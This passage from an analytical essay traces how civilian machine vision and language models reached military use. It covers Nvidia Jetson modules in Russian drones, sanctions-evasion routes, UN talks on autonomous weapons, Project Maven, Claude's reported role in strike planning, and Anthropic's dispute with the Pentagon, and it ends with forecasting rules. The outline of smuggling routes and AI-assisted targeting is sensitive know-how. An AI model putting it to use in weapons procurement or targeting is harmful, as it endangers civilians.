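Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion, but Ukrainian investigators have since found its Jetson computers in several kinds of Russian drone and in a cruise missile. According to OODA Loop, the model in the S-71M missile went on sale a year after Nvidia left, so it was not old stock. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports markings suggesting that the processor was packaged in October 2025. Ukraine announced the find in August 2026, so the processor went from packaging to a recovered weapon in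 about ten months at most.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle studied customs records going back to February 2022 and found that more than 300 companies had sent at least $108 million of Nvidia hardware to Russia, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, adds that most of the companies did this only once. This makes sanctions hard to apply, since blacklisting a company achieves little if it has already made its only shipment.

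*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's review of the evidence, describes two of the routes into Russia. One is through Hong Kong. Reuters reported that shippers there sent about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods to Russia between August and December 2023, including the Jetson TX2, the model that Ukrainians had found in the Lancet. The other is through Chinese manufacturers, who build Nvidia modules into their own computers, such as the Leetop minicomputer in the V2U. TechSpot reported earlier that smugglers also pass the goods off as ordinary electronics and split them into small shipments, which front companies in Turkey and several parts of Asia send on.

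Most of the $108 million was probably not for weapons, since the figure covers every kind of Nvidia hardware. But 1% of it would buy 2,700 Jetsons at $400 each, enough to supply the V2U for two to three months at its reported launch rate of 30 to 50 a day. An embargo that stopped 99% of the trade could still leave enough for a drone programme.

Sanctions may have made Jetsons more expensive or limited how many Russia could get. The Geran-2 contains a prototyping kit, perhaps because its makers had to buy whatever they could find. Nobody has published what Russian arms makers pay or whether they have run short, so the size of any effect is unknown.

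After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company checks where its products go, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia could probably check more than it does, but it sells Jetsons to schools, factories and researchers worldwide, and has pointed out that resellers offer used ones.

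### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working out a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

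The talks took place under a treaty on conventional weapons whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them, including the countries developing the weapons, can block an agreement. Seven countries, not led by any of the main developers, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, who had announced the 2015 open letter calling for a ban, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Some observers want governments to start new talks outside the treaty, which would avoid the veto but probably leave out the armies that matter most.

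An agreement to continue talks can't have slowed the transfer by December 2026. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty might not restrict Maven's detectors or terminal guidance. The organisers of the 2015 letter can't claim to have prevented anything, though the 2015 and 2018 warnings helped bring the subject to governments. The discussions have so far produced no rule that binds an army.

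### Software, cloud services and chips

Brundage and colleagues expected hardware to be easier to govern than software and thought cloud services would be a useful place to apply rules. They were right that software is hard to contain.

| What people tried to restrict | Who could refuse? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Maven | Google | Other companies took over |
| YOLO | Nobody, once it was public | Others released new versions within months |
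| Imagery-analysis software | American exporters | The control was narrow and apparently lapsed in 2023 |
| Nvidia's Jetson computers | Nvidia and its resellers | Modules kept reaching Russia |
| Cloud AI services | The company running the service | Companies refused some customers and helped others |

Chips do have an identifiable maker, but the maker loses track of them after the first sale. The same is true of drones. DJI's large market share had made it the obvious candidate for control in 2018. It suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones.

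With a cloud service, the company keeps the model and can cut a customer off at any time. Anthropic blocked many of the requests from the rocket builders in Yemen, while Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the downloadable Kimi K3, can't block anyone who already has a copy. Microsoft cut off an Israeli defence ministry unit from some services in 2025, though the issue was phone calls rather than images. But a company can also knowingly help a military customer, as Google did with the Gemini request.

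None of these cases passes the stricter test. Maven never went a year without suppliers, Russia kept obtaining Jetsons, and nobody has shown that Microsoft's decision left any Israeli unit unable to interpret images. Claim 8 deserves about a quarter of a mark, for the refusals companies did make.

There is also little sign that these efforts made any of the other predictions fail. The clearest failure so far is claim 6, on terrorists and small groups. These efforts can hardly explain it, since a group that wanted to try could still download YOLO and buy a used Jetson.

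## What does this record suggest for forecasting similar transfers?

Civilian machine vision took between two and eight years to reach the military uses that people warned about in 2018. Forecasters can use those delays as a starting point for other technologies, but most of the evidence comes from one war and one Pentagon programme.

### How long did each step take?

| Starting event | Later military event | Interval |
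|---|---|---|
| Google releases TensorFlow, 2015 | Maven's software labels drone video in Somalia, late 2017 | About 2 years |
| Maven's software reaches Somalia, late 2017 | The 18th Airborne Corps starts testing Maven for targeting, 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| Maven's software reaches Somalia, late 2017 | The corps frequently passes likely targets to Ukraine, May 2022 | About 4½ years |
| Redmon and Farhadi release YOLOv3, April 2018 | Ukrainian and Russian drones lock on to targets, mid to late 2023 | A little over 5 years |
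| Redmon and Farhadi release YOLOv3, April 2018 | A Russian drone that was apparently choosing its own aim point kills three people, July 2026 | A little over 8 years |

These intervals between events don't prove that one tool led to the next. Google's Maven contract began only about three months before the software reached Somalia, and nobody has published which programs those first models used. No one has shown that the drones of 2023 ran Redmon and Farhadi's detector, and simpler tracking software could have been enough.

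The intervals also depend on the starting date. Target lock came about 11 years after a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and about six years after the computer inside the Lancet went on sale in 2017.

The war in Ukraine probably shortened several of these intervals. When Russia invaded in February 2022, nearly four of the five years between the free detector and the first lock-ons had passed. The first reports of lock-ons came about 17 months later. The length of that interval therefore depended partly on when a large war broke out. If the invasion had come in 2020, the interval might have been closer to three years, and without a war there might still have been no lock-ons.

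The table omits transfers that haven't happened, such as terrorist drones that find their own targets by camera, so the typical lag looks shorter than it is.

### Cost, organisation and complexity

Adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, tries to explain why some armies adopt new technology sooner than others. According to the theory, an army needs enough money to buy or build an innovation, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. The British navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw carriers mainly as a base for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

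Horowitz applied the theory to AI in May 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected Project Maven to be fairly easy to adopt, because software that processes drone video doesn't threaten any high-status military job. He thought technology with civilian buyers, such as railways, spreads faster than purely military technology, such as stealth. He also noted that training a neural network takes much more computing power than running it.

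Much of this has proved accurate. Labelling video was the least disruptive use and came first. Using the same detections for targeting required moving money and work between branches of the Army, and it took longer. Once trained, detectors ran on computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukraine had vision-guided drones at about the same time as Russia.

But Maven met more resistance than Horowitz expected. Its first users unplugged it. Kraus writes that a "pointed skeptic" of the project took over the agency that had absorbed much of it in 2022, and came to support it within a few years. Software can still meet resistance if it works badly, even when it threatens nobody's career.

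The theory is also much better at explaining who can adopt a technology than when they will. By 2018 the detector was free, the computer was sold in shops, and terminal guidance needed no new branch of the army. On cost and organisation alone, several armies could have fielded it by 2020. They did so only after Russian and Ukrainian jamming made it valuable. Horowitz mentioned electronic warfare as an obstacle, because he thought military AI might need protection that civilian products lack, which would make it harder to copy. That was true of Skydio's radios, but jamming was mostly a reason to adopt vision software.

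Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical that weapons spread easily. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) examines loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and finds that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to make or adopt them. It concludes that worries about drones spreading "appear significantly exaggerated". *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) adds that drones are unlikely to redistribute military power, because using them takes an expensive supporting network and long experience.

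Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue more generally that complex weapons are hard to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each added part can clash with the others. A country that wants to copy one needs specialised laboratories, test sites and tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by experience and can't fully write down. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and stole large amounts of American data, but Gilli and Gilli judged its plane still inferior after more than twenty years. They expected military use of AI and robotics to be hard for the same reasons.

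Gilli and Gilli's forecast about drones has held up poorly. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months of 2026, and Hezbollah apparently builds attack drones with 3D printers. Gilli and Gilli were thinking of imitators who want to match the original's performance. Their argument applies much less to cheap, expendable weapons. Russia's Molniya, made of foam and plywood, doesn't have to be a good aircraft, because Russia can afford to lose most of them.

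Gilli and Gilli's argument fits Maven better. Five years after the project began, its models still couldn't reliably recognise tanks in snow, and soldiers learned from using an algorithm when to switch it off. Another army could not have gained that experience by downloading. The argument may also explain why the Chinese army publishes so many requests for AI but has shown so little of it in service, though secrecy would explain that too.

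The two sides have argued in print, including in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019). Their most useful dispute for forecasters is about how to measure how easily an organisation can change. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age, but Gilli and Gilli argued in a reply published by the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size was a better measure. Horowitz admits that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

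By either measure, small and young armed groups should have been among the first to use vision-guided drones. They seem not to have been, probably because drones flown by a pilot over a cable already met their needs. Neither theory gives much weight to whether a group needs the technology.

### A second case: language models

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and summarise. They became widely popular after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. According to CSIS, Palantir published a demonstration in 2023 in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about an imaginary battlefield and the assistant suggests what to do. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks, where Claude became part of the Maven Smart System.

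The American military reportedly used Claude in the capture of President Maduro. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, dates the capture to January 2026, while CSIS dates it to February. The war with Iran began on 28 February. A week later, The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the military had relied on Maven, which included Claude, in the opening strikes.

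Accounts differ on what Claude did in the Iran war. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on the Post, says that Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets.

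Both could be right, because "the system" may mean Maven as a whole, which was nominating targets before it had a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, described a role somewhere in between, in which language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. It is therefore fairly well established that American staff had a language model in the software they used to plan strikes, but much less clear that the model chose any targets.

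| | Machine vision | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Public release to first military availability | 2015 to 2017, about 2 years | 2022 to 2024, 2 years |
| Public release to reported help with targeting in a war | 2015 to 2022, about 6½ years | 2022 to 2026, a little over 3 years |
| Main route into the Pentagon | Contracts with many companies | One company's model, inside Palantir's software |
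| Used on board weapons? | Yes, since 2023 | No well-documented case |

The first step took about as long in both cases. The second took half as long for language models, but this is weak evidence that armies have become quicker at adopting AI. Before the Army could use machine vision, Palantir had to build the Smart System and the Army had to learn to use it. When language models arrived, more than 20,000 people already had the software. The models had also been trained on very broad material, so nobody had to spend years labelling pictures of tanks. A forecaster should expect short lags for anything that plugs into a system soldiers already have.

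In 2018 Horowitz gave battle-management software as an example of military AI that might have no civilian counterpart and would therefore spread slowly. Battle-management software has since incorporated a general-purpose commercial model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that when the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

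The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the government's fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic says that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

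The Pentagon kept using Claude in the meantime. A Pentagon official said the department had depended on a single supplier and connecting others to classified networks took a lot of work. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using it, about two months later than planned. OpenAI, Google and xAI took Anthropic's place. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was also starting to deploy leading models tuned for military work.

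As with Google in 2018, the dispute led to a change of supplier but didn't stop the use. Google chose to leave and its algorithms stayed behind, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep the contract on its own terms and the Pentagon removed its model. This suggests that a company's objections are a poor reason to forecast a long delay when rivals have similar products. Objections may matter more when a technology has only one good supplier, though even then the Pentagon kept its existing model for seven months of war.

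Language models also reached the other side of the same war, without a Pentagon contract. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* reports that the targets also included Israeli individuals.

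### Rules for a forecaster

A useful forecast names the use, the actor and the scale. "Drones will use machine vision to hit targets" came true in 2023 if one drone is enough, and in 2025 if it means regular use by Ukrainian units. If it means most drones, it had not come true by December 2026, on the public evidence.

The forecast also needs a date and a test, as in "By the end of 2029, Russia or Ukraine will have launched at least 1,000 drones with a language model on board, according to wreckage or an official statement." A forecaster can assign this a probability today and calculate a Brier score in 2030. The record suggests allowing about two years between a public release and a first military trial, and about two more between first use in combat and regular use. The second figure comes only from guided drones in Ukraine, so it should have a wide range.

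Procurement often gives some warning of military use. The Pentagon approved Maven about eight months before the software reached Somalia, and Palantir announced its deal with Anthropic about 14 months before the reported use in Venezuela. But militaries also fund systems they never adopt. The American navy tested the X-47B, a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, then chose to spend its money on a refuelling drone, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance.

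Recovered hardware can also give warning, as the Lancet's Nvidia computer did some months before clear signs of target lock appeared. But it is available only where weapons are crashing, so it would have given no warning about Maven or China.

Collections of labelled military images are in one respect a better sign that a transfer is coming, because they have few civilian uses. Volunteers in Ukraine were gathering such images in 2022, a year before the first lock-ons. But a forecaster who watched only training data would have missed the military use of language models, and the dataset of American warships that surfaced in 2023 has not led to any known weapon.

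All these signs appeared a few months to a little over a year in advance, so they can improve a forecast for next year but are not much help with one for the next decade.

Over longer periods, the better guide is whether there is a problem that people can't handle without the new tool. Jamming created such a problem for drone operators, and Maven began because analysts could not watch all the video. For language models, the problem was probably paperwork. Cukor said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The forecaster also has to ask whether something simpler would solve the same problem, as fibre-optic cable did for many drones.

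It is also much easier to forecast that an army will use a tool than to forecast what the army will achieve with it. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In July the American commander had reportedly said that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

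On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab in one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Defense One gives 175 deaths. Defense One reports that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, and that American intelligence apparently missed the change. It concludes that targets came faster than staff could check them.

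That is plausible, and it adds to the thin evidence that human review has weakened in the American military. But old information caused such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. The Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab by late November 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed.

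### How far can two cases go?

One or two cases support only weak rules. A rule that was right half the time would have a one in four chance of fitting both. The cases also aren't independent, since both involve Project Maven and Palantir. The transfer happened in both, and a fair test would include civilian technologies that armies tried and dropped. Gilli and Gilli had about as much evidence in 2016, when they looked at three kinds of drone and several rich countries, and their conclusion looked wrong within ten years.

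The objection is stronger against some rules than others. The advice to name the use, the actor, the scale and the date would hold even if machine vision had never reached a weapon, because it makes forecasts possible to check. The two-year lags and the importance of jamming come only from these cases, so forecasters should treat them as first guesses and drop them quickly if the next transfer goes differently.
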